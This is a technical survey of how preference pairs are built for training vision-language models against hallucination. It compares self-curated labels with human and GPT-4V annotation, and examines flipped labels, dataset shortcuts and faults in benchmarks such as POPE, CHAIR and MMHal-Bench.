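VaPR, the dataset of Wadhawan and colleagues, keeps the image unchanged. GPT-4o receives a question, its reference answer and the type of task, and changes only the words in the answer that matter for that task. For example, one reference answer places a man next to a baby elephant in the water, and the edited version places him far from it, at the water's edge. For colours, counts and captions, GPT-4o also gets a list of changes it has used often, so that it does not keep repeating the same ones, such as changing four to six.

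The method uses a text editor because language models interpret text more reliably than vision-language models interpret pictures. The rejected answers are usually longer, but typically by only about one token.

Human annotators reviewed 500 of the roughly 30,000 pairs and found that 97% met the criteria for a good rejected answer. This strongly supports the editing step, but the editor works without the image, so the label also depends on the reference being correct. If the reference miscounts six planes as four, an edit to "six" makes the correct answer the rejected one.

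Training on VaPR brought average relative gains across ten benchmarks of 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for the newer Qwen2.5-VL. Low-scoring benchmarks strongly influence such averages. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a rise from 16.8 to 20.6 on one of them counts as a 23% gain. Ordinary fine-tuning on VaPR made all the models worse on average, which suggests that the improvement came from the contrast between the answers.

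VaPR's pairs are not self-curated, since another model writes the errors and the chosen answers come from a dataset. That other model need not be commercial. Models trained on edits by the open model Qwen3-32B reached 99% of the performance of those trained on GPT-4o's edits. Wadhawan and colleagues also suggest using confident answers from the model being trained as the chosen ones and editing errors into copies of them, but they have not tested this.

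### When the rejected answer is correct

Distorting an image makes a mistake more likely but does not guarantee one. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly with the original image, and its answers with the distorted image are independent of its original answers.

| Accuracy with the altered image | Only the chosen answer is correct | Only the rejected answer is correct | Both are correct | Both are wrong |
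|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 14% | 56% | 6% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 10% | 72% | 2% | 8% | 18% |

With mild distortion, an estimated one-third or more of the pairs with exactly one correct answer have flipped labels. The true share is probably lower, because a model that misreads the clear picture will usually misread the distorted one too. Removing pairs with identical answers eliminates some of the pairs in which both answers are correct, but not those in which the correct answers are worded differently.

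In an example from Amirloo and colleagues, the reference answer describes a photograph of Big Ben as a famous attraction in London. Given a noisy copy of the photograph, LLaVA-1.6 correctly identified the Elizabeth Tower, "the clock tower at the north end of the Palace of Westminster". The method would label this answer as rejected, even though it is more precise than the reference. With 98% of the image vectors masked, the model described a clock tower and a blue sky, which is vaguer than the reference but not obviously wrong.

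Even hiding the whole image does not always produce a mistake. On the last attempt, when the model wrote freely with every image vector masked, 7% of its answers still matched the reference in meaning. Amirloo and colleagues think that some questions are easy to guess and that the model may have memorised other answers, since LLaVA-1.6 had trained on this data. BDHS's similarity check cannot catch every answer that lacks a mistake, because it only detects changes of meaning, and an answer can change the meaning without introducing an error, as the Big Ben answer does.

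### When the error is too obvious

The strongest distortion gives the most accurate labels in the table, but SeVa's model did worse with strong noise than with weak noise. A correct label helps little if the model can identify the rejected answer without using the image.

Amirloo and colleagues saw this when they had GPT-4 write errors into good answers. They told it to make the errors realistic enough that someone who saw only the text could not spot them. In side experiments, they used a less capable model to write the errors, or added giveaway sentences such as "This response is factually incorrect." The more obvious the corruption, the worse the trained model performed. They give no figures for these experiments, so the size of the effect is unknown.

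Carefully made data can still contain subtler giveaways, as their test of reward models suggests. The table shows the share of unseen pairs that each model ordered correctly. All the models are based on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | POVID | RLHF-V | VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID (errors added to the original) | 99% | 24% | 56% |
| RLHF-V (errors removed from the original) | 12% | 86% | 52% |
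| VLFeedback (ranked answers) | 61% | 54% | 81% |

The first two models did far worse than chance on each other's data, whereas a model that had learned to compare answers with the image should do better than chance on all three datasets. This fits the group's hypothesis that the two models had learned to recognise the unedited answer. Length alone cannot explain the result, because the rejected answer is longer in 76% of POVID's pairs, so a rule that always picked the shorter answer would fall well short of 99%.

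Mixing the two datasets removes this shortcut, because the unedited answer is then preferred in some pairs and rejected in others. A reward model based on LLaVA-1.6-7B and trained on both datasets correctly ordered 97% of POVID pairs and 68% of RLHF-V pairs, compared with 34% of RLHF-V pairs when trained on POVID alone. It still correctly ordered only 63% of VLFeedback pairs, which contain ordinary answers.

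Because of the shortcut, the trained model's answers collapsed when the group used the POVID reward model for reinforcement learning. DPO on the same pairs worked, as POVID's results above show, so a dataset with a shortcut can still be useful. But DPO may also exploit the shortcut. Wadhawan and colleagues tracked how often the model ranked its training pairs correctly during DPO, as measured by DPO's implied reward. With POVID this soon reached 100%, while with VaPR it rose more slowly and did not level off at 100%. With SIMA's ranked pairs, a fifth of which contained two identical answers, it stayed near 50%.

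### Ranked and corrupted pairs at the same size

Amirloo and colleagues compared ranked pairs with corrupted ones, using 5,000 examples from VLFeedback for each. The ranked pairs came with the dataset. To make the corrupted pairs, they kept the preferred answers and replaced each rejected answer with a version of the preferred one that GPT-4 had added errors to. The last two rows of the table come from follow-up experiments, which took their questions and preferred answers from a narrower part of VLFeedback.

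| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench, graded with the image | LLaVA-Bench in the Wild | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.9 |
| From 12 models | Ranked lower by GPT-4V | 86.3 | 3.00 | 83.1 | 43.2 |
| From 12 models | Errors from GPT-4 | 85.6 | 3.33 | 86.7 | 38.0 |
| From LLaVA-1.5-7B | Errors from GPT-4 | 87.5 | 3.01 | 88.6 | 42.2 |
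| From LLaVA-1.5-7B | BDHS | 88.1 | 2.87 | 86.7 | 43.4 |

The corrupted pairs did better on MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench but lost more than five points on MM-Vet, so neither kind of pair was better overall. The group searched over training settings and reported the best result for each method, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

The constructed pairs still depended on ranking, because the chosen answers in both sets had been picked using GPT-4V's ratings. The experiment changed only the rejected answers. Amirloo and colleagues argue that a developer could find reasonable chosen answers more cheaply, for instance from users' thumbs-up ratings.

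LLaVA-1.5-7B is generally weaker than LLaVA-1.6-7B, the model being trained, but its best answers worked about as well as GPT-4V's when used as the chosen answers. In an otherwise similar run, GPT-4V's answers gave 3.02 on MMHal-Bench and 86.8 on LLaVA-Bench. Replacing GPT-4's errors with BDHS lowered the scores on both benchmarks somewhat, but they were still higher than before preference training, and MM-Vet was only half a point lower than before.

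## Models trained on self-curated pairs compared with human and AI annotation

In most published comparisons, small vision-language models trained on self-curated pairs score at least as well as the same models trained on human or GPT-4V labels. Most of these comparisons use LLaVA-1.5. Tests that keep the base model and the questions fixed give more mixed results, and the same method can score very differently in different papers.

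### CSR and SIMA on LLaVA-1.5

*Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* compares CSR with training on human preferences, GPT-4V's ratings and two kinds of constructed pairs. It also tests "plain self-rewarding", which applies the text-only method of Yuan and colleagues to LLaVA without an image score. The last column, calculated from the published results, averages the ten scores other than the two CHAIR measures, on a scale of 0 to 100.

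| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Source of the labels | Captions with a hallucinated object | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated | LLaVA-Bench in the Wild | Average of ten other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8% | 14.9% | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| VLFeedback | GPT-4V's ratings, about 80,000 questions | 40.3% | 13.2% | 62.1 | 65.2 |
| Human preferences (LLaVA-RLHF) | Crowdworkers, 10,000 pairs | 38.7% | 11.3% | 63.7 | 65.4 |
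| POVID | Errors added by GPT-4V, 17,000 examples | 35.2% | 8.3% | 68.7 | 66.9 |
| RLHF-V | Human corrections, 1,400 prompts | 29.7% | 7.5% | 65.4 | 67.0 |
| Plain self-rewarding | The model itself | 24.0% | 6.7% | 61.2 | 67.4 |
| CSR | Likelihood and CLIP, about 13,000 questions in each of three rounds | 21.0% | 6.0% | 71.1 | 69.2 |

Even the models trained with plain self-rewarding hallucinated less than every model trained on human or GPT-4V data. But plain self-rewarding lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 63.4 to 61.2 for the 7B model and from 70.7 to 65.6 for the 13B model. CSR raised that score for both sizes, which accounts for more than half of its lead over plain self-rewarding in the last column. Without the CHAIR measures, the other methods all score within about a point of the untrained model.

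The gain also depends on the base model. CSR improved LLaVA-1.5-7B by an average of 7.6% but Vila 7B, another open model, by only 3.4%, according to the CSR paper.

SIMA, whose judge is given a reference answer, also did well in its developers' tests. Wang and colleagues used 17,000 questions and compared SIMA with four alternatives on LLaVA-1.5-7B. One of them, HA-DPO, has GPT rewrite a model's answers to remove hallucinations.

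| Training | Captions with a hallucinated object | Mentioned objects that are hallucinated | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 11.7% | 2.04 |
| LLaVA-RLHF, with a reward model trained on human choices | 45.3% | 11.1% | 2.11 |
| HA-DPO | 46.5% | 10.7% | 1.97 |
| POVID | 48.4% | 11.3% | 2.28 |
| Reference answers as the chosen ones | 47.3% | 11.2% | 2.00 |
| SIMA | 40.9% | 10.4% | 2.30 |

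The row with reference answers is the most informative because SIMA uses the same kind of answers, but only to judge the model's own. Training directly on reference answers reduced the share of captions with a hallucination by 3.5 points, compared with 9.9 points for SIMA. This fits the evidence for on-policy data, but it gives little indication of how well a model would do without a reference answer.

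SIMA helped the 13B model less, reducing the share from 48.6% to 45.8%. Wang and colleagues trained that model for one pass over the data instead of three because it tended to overfit.

### Apple's test with a weak and a strong judge

Amirloo and colleagues tested self-labelling without reference answers using online DPO, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and a judge labels them as they appear. They trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on questions from POVID. In one run the judge was also LLaVA-1.6-7B, and in another it was the 34B version. The table also includes a model trained by ordinary DPO on POVID's pairs, which contain errors written by GPT-4V.

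| Source of the labels | MMHal-Bench, text-only grader | MMHal-Bench, grader sees the image | LLaVA-Bench in the Wild | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.95 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 43.94 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 2.52 | 2.72 | 81.6 | 40.73 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 2.88 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 43.26 |
| Errors from GPT-4V | 3.16 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 40.60 |

According to the grader that sees the image, the model trained on its own labels hallucinated about as much as before. It also lost 3.2 points on MM-Vet. The model trained on the larger judge's labels avoided most of that loss and scored better on MMHal-Bench. Only the judge changed between these two runs, so the comparison is good evidence that the judge's quality matters.

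The size of the effect is uncertain. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, each scored from 0 to 6. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, a model's average score has a margin of error of about 0.4, which is larger than the difference of 0.22 between the two judges. Comparing models on the same questions reduces that error somewhat, but differences between training runs add to it. GPT-4V's errors caused a similar loss on MM-Vet, so that loss is not specific to self-labelling.

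Amirloo and colleagues also compared their method with human annotation, using RLHF-V's questions and images. On MMHal-Bench with the image-aware grader, training on the human corrections gave 3.26, and training on the model's own answers, ranked by the 34B judge, gave 3.27. On LLaVA-Bench, the human corrections gave 70.6 and the ranked answers gave 79.7. The corrected answers originally came from other models, so the difference could come from the answers as much as from the labels.

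The human corrections had the same weakness when the group cut three datasets to 5,000 examples each and trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on them.

| Data | MMHal-Bench, grader sees the image | LLaVA-Bench in the Wild | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
| RLHF-V (human corrections) | 3.35 | 72.1 | 64.7% |
| VLFeedback (GPT-4V's ratings) | 3.00 | 83.1 | 68.0% |
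| POVID (errors from GPT-4V) | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8% |

Training on human corrections gave the best hallucination score, but the model then described less of each image. A developer who wants informative answers might prefer either of the AI-annotated datasets.

### Three rankers for the same model

A more favourable result for self-labelling comes from Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaVA-Critic*. They used LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a stronger open model from 2024, and questions from LLaVA-RLHF. The model wrote five answers to each question, a ranker scored them, and the best and worst formed a pair. They repeated this for three rounds with each of three rankers:

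- **Self-judge.** LLaVA-OneVision-7B ranked the answers without any training as a judge.
- **Human-trained reward model.** This came from LLaVA-RLHF and had learned from crowdworkers' choices.
- **Trained critic.** LLaVA-Critic is LLaVA-OneVision fine-tuned on 113,000 judging examples. GPT-4o or GPT-4V supplied most of the scores and preferences, and about 15,000 examples used human choices or corrections.

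The critic compared every pair of answers in both orders, making 20 comparisons per question, and the results were combined into one score per answer.

| Ranker | LLaVA-Bench in the Wild | LLaVA-Wilder | WildVision-Bench | LiveBench | Video captions | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 90.7 | 67.8 | 54.0 | 77.1 | 3.75 | 3.19 |
| Self-judge | 98.6 | 70.9 | 66.6 | 84.0 | 3.77 | 3.79 |
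| Human-trained reward model | 97.5 | 70.3 | 64.1 | 83.1 | 3.84 | 4.01 |
| Trained critic | 100.3 | 71.6 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

The self-judge improved all six scores. On every benchmark except video captions, its gain was at least 80% of the critic's. It beat the human-trained reward model on four of the six. The human-trained model did best on MMHal-Bench, the only one of the six designed to measure hallucination, although the differences are again small for a test of 96 questions.

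The critic's lead may partly come from its training data, which included the grading instructions for LLaVA-Bench, LLaVA-Wilder, WildVision-Bench and MMHal-Bench, with scores from GPT-4o, but none of the benchmarks' own questions. GPT models also grade these benchmarks, so the critic may have learned which answers GPT models score highly as well as what makes an answer accurate.

A 72B version of the critic beat the human-trained reward model on all six benchmarks, but that experiment did not include a self-judge. Xiong and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4o as the ranker for three rounds would have cost about $690.

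The critic was also compared with earlier methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. WildVision-Bench uses questions like those people ask in an online arena, and GPT compares each answer with one from Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Questions | LLaVA-Bench in the Wild | WildVision-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.4 | 20.4 | 1.94 | 31.1 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 9,400 | 63.7 | 19.8 | 1.90 | 31.1 |
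| SIMA | 17,000 | 66.1 | 17.6 | 1.81 | 31.6 |
| CSR | 15,000 | 71.1 | 20.0 | 1.96 | 33.9 |
| RLAIF-V | 33,800 | 72.7 | 19.2 | 3.04 | 26.7 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 9,400 | 73.5 | 29.2 | 2.07 | 32.2 |

Only the critic improved the WildVision-Bench score. SIMA, CSR and RLAIF-V raised the LLaVA-Bench score but scored slightly lower than the untrained model on WildVision-Bench. SIMA also scored lower than the untrained model on MMHal-Bench, although its developers had reported a gain. Part of this discrepancy may come from the grader, because OpenAI had withdrawn the original version of GPT-4 and Xiong and colleagues had to use a different one.

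### RLAIF-V with its own labels and with another model's

For the LLaVA-1.5-7B model, RLAIF-V sampled answers from the model being trained but used a newer model to label them. Yu, Xu and colleagues give the source of this feedback as LLaVA-NeXT, another name for LLaVA-1.6. RLAIF-V's score of 3.04 is therefore not a result for self-labelling, although Wadhawan and colleagues list the method under self-generated feedback.

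In RLAIF-V, the true self-feedback result is for OmniLMM, a 12B model that labelled its own answers. According to the figures that Amirloo and colleagues reprint, its MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.14 to 3.36. LLaVA-1.5-7B gained much more, from 1.94 to 3.04, but it also started from a much lower score, so these two results aren't enough to tell how much of the difference comes from the labels.

The training that improved LLaVA-1.5-7B also lowered its MM-Vet score by 4.4 points and its perception score on MME, a broad test of yes-or-no questions, from 1,511 to 1,363. Neither CSR nor LLaVA-Critic caused losses of that size.

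### Labels from a panel of similar models

A model that repeats its own mistakes when judging answers might benefit from other models' judgments. Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* with a method called Panel of Peers. Their panel has three models with the same vision encoder and training data but different language models: Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B.

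Each of the three models writes 15 answers to a question, and all three grade all 45 answers without a reference answer. They give 1 to 5 points for each of five qualities, including correctness and helpfulness. The method divides each judge's total by 25, which gives a reward between 0.2 and 1, and then averages the rewards over the judges. The chosen answer needs a reward of at least 0.85, and the rejected one must be 0.75 lower. Since no answer can score below 0.2, only pairs with one answer near the top of the scale and the other near the bottom meet this margin.

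This produced about 300,000 pairs per round. The models then trained on them with SimPO, a loss similar to DPO that needs no reference model. Over three rounds, the Vicuna model's average score on 15 benchmarks rose from 48 to about 57. Hernandez and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on the existing answers to 900,000 questions, the same number used in the panel's three rounds, but its average score reached only 54.0.

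That favours the panel over ordinary dataset annotation, but it is a weak test against careful human labels because the dataset's answers were short and sometimes wrong. Nearly half of the panel's total gain came from four benchmarks whose training sets were in the data mixture. The Vicuna model rose from 66.8 to 86.4 on ScienceQA, one of these four, but only from 86.1 to 87.0 on POPE.

Other models write and grade many of the answers in the panel's pairs, so the pairs are not strictly self-curated. In one experiment, the panel only picked the best answer, without any training. Excluding each model's grades for its own answers made little difference, but taking all the answers from a single model lowered the results, which suggests that variety among the answers matters more than keeping models from grading themselves. Using larger models as judges improved the results.

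### Newer base models

Most of the evidence, including recent work, still comes from LLaVA-1.5. In the late-2025 comparison by Yu, Xu and colleagues, the three methods with the lowest hallucination rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B all used outside feedback, from GPT-4V, LLaVA-NeXT or a classifier based on Qwen2-VL. Even the 2026 method *RLSF-V* is reported to be only competitive with human and AI feedback, without a large lead like CSR's.

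Stronger models may gain less from any of these datasets. The VaPR pairs helped Qwen2.5-VL much less than LLaVA-1.5. Earlier work had reported that VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V all raised LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet scores, but Amirloo and colleagues found that all three lowered LLaVA-1.6's scores. They suspect that the datasets lack the specialised knowledge a stronger model would need to improve.

*NOBODY Was There* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison on a current model, Qwen3.5-9B. Every run uses the same training settings and a random sample of 5,844 pairs from a single dataset, such as CSR or VLFeedback. The exception is RLHF-V, which has only 5,415 usable pairs. Caption quality is judged by Qwen3.5-27B, which was not used to make the data. It compares each pair of captions in both orders, and a model wins only if its caption is preferred both times.

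This design removes differences in data size, base model and training settings. But it cannot test whether Qwen3.5 could label its own answers. CSR's pairs contain answers from LLaVA-1.5, so they are off-policy for Qwen3.5. A full test of self-curation would have Qwen3.5 sample and rank a new set of answers.

### The same method with different results

The next table shows how much published results vary for two of the methods. Each figure is the percentage of answers or captions that contain a hallucination, for models listed as LLaVA-1.5-7B.

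| Training | CHAIR, in CSR's paper | CHAIR, in SIMA's paper | Object HalBench, in Yu, Xu and colleagues | AMBER, in Yu, Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 50.8 | 55.0 | 34.7 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 38.7 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 46.6 |
| POVID | 35.2 | 48.4 | 36.7 | 28.6 |

POVID reduced the hallucination rate by 13.6 points in CSR's paper but by 2.4 in SIMA's. LLaVA-RLHF beat POVID in SIMA's table but lost to it everywhere else, and on AMBER, LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated more than the untrained model. Whether human or AI annotation looks better could therefore depend on which results are compared.

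The two CHAIR columns come from different tests. SIMA's test used 5,000 COCO photographs randomly paired with five questions, and CHAIR scores change with the wording of the question. The LLaVA-RLHF models may differ too, since Wang and colleagues describe LLaVA-RLHF as based on LLaVA-1.5-7B, whereas Hernandez and colleagues say it started from the original LLaVA.

Many baseline figures are also copied from earlier papers. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* takes most of its baselines from POVID's paper, and the same figures reappear in Hernandez and colleagues' table a year later. Any fault in the original test would carry over to the later tables, so their agreement does not independently confirm the figures.

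Copying can also exaggerate a gain. Hernandez and colleagues' detailed results give their Vicuna model 65.8 on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test, before the first round. It scores 67.9 after that round, so the panel's pairs added 2.1 points. The main table lists LLaVA-1.5-7B at 58.6, which makes the gain look like 9.3 points. On MMBench, another multiple-choice test, the gain is 2.2 points but looks like 4.4.

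Papers report different scores for the same model even before preference training. LLaVA-1.5-13B starts at 70.7 on LLaVA-Bench in CSR's paper and 66.5 in SIMA's. SIMA's trained version reached 67.4, which is higher than its own baseline but lower than CSR's.

Differences in data size also complicate the comparison. Wadhawan and colleagues avoid some copying by testing the models that each project released, but those models were trained on different numbers of questions. The size given for a single dataset can also vary between papers. CSR has 13,000 questions in its own paper, 15,000 in Xiong and colleagues' table and 17,000 in Hernandez and colleagues'.

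Dataset size can change which dataset looks better. When Amirloo and colleagues increased VLFeedback from 5,000 to 80,000 examples with the same annotator, the LLaVA-Bench score rose from 83.1 to 90.6, but accuracy on POPE fell from 86.3% to 81.8%.

### Faults in the benchmarks

Amirloo and colleagues noticed that their models' accuracy on POPE rarely fell outside the 86% to 88% range, even when other scores improved. They reviewed 100 answers that the benchmark had marked wrong and found that the benchmark's own answer was incorrect or disputable in about 20 cases. For example, people from different countries may disagree about whether a vehicle is a car or a truck.

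A model with 87% accuracy gets 13% of the questions wrong. If a fifth of those errors are really faults in the benchmark, its accuracy should be 2.6 points higher, which is more than twice the 1.1-point gap between CSR and the untrained model. Correcting the benchmark could also lower a model's score on questions where its answer matched an incorrect answer key, so the ranking of methods might change in either direction.

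The group found that MMHal-Bench's original grader had passed some answers with hallucinations as correct and counted some correct answers as hallucinations. The choice of grader affects the verdict on self-labelling. Training LLaVA-1.6-7B on its own labels lowered its score from 2.95 to 2.52 with the original grader, but hardly changed it with the grader that sees the image.

A model can improve its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects, without recognising any of them more accurately. Suppose each object it mentions has an 8% chance of being hallucinated, independently of the others. Mentioning four objects instead of eight would then reduce the chance that a caption contains a hallucination from 49% to 28%.

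The share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated would stay at 8% in this example, which makes it a useful check. For CSR, that share fell from 14.9% to 6.0%. Mentioning fewer objects would not explain this drop unless the model mainly left out the ones it was likely to get wrong. For SIMA, the share fell only from 11.7% to 10.4%, a relative drop of 11%, while the share of captions with a hallucination fell by 19%. Shorter descriptions may explain part of SIMA's improvement. In one of the paper's examples, the description of a cat on a bench shrinks from 79 words to 56 and no longer mentions the cat's colours.

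Amirloo and colleagues therefore recommend that papers reporting CHAIR also report how many of an image's known objects the model mentions. The main tables for CSR and SIMA leave this out.

### Better scores without accurate labels

As with CSR's results, benchmark scores are a poor guide to label accuracy here. Before it was trained as a critic, LLaVA-OneVision-7B agreed with people on only 64% of pairs, excluding ties, yet its labels produced large gains. LLaVA-1.6-7B picked the answer marked as preferred in existing datasets 79% to 93% of the time, but its labels gave almost no improvement in Apple's test.

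These accuracy figures come from different kinds of pairs, so they do not show that LLaVA-OneVision was the worse judge. The training methods also differed. Xiong and colleagues paired the best and worst of five answers, which usually produces fewer flipped labels than pairing two random answers. Some of their gain could also come from a style that both the ranker and the benchmark's grader rate highly.

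Training on the chosen answers alone can improve a model. Hernandez and colleagues fine-tuned their Vicuna model on only the panel's best answers and matched the average score of preference training. However, this did not reduce hallucination, and they believe the model learns to avoid it from the rejected answers.
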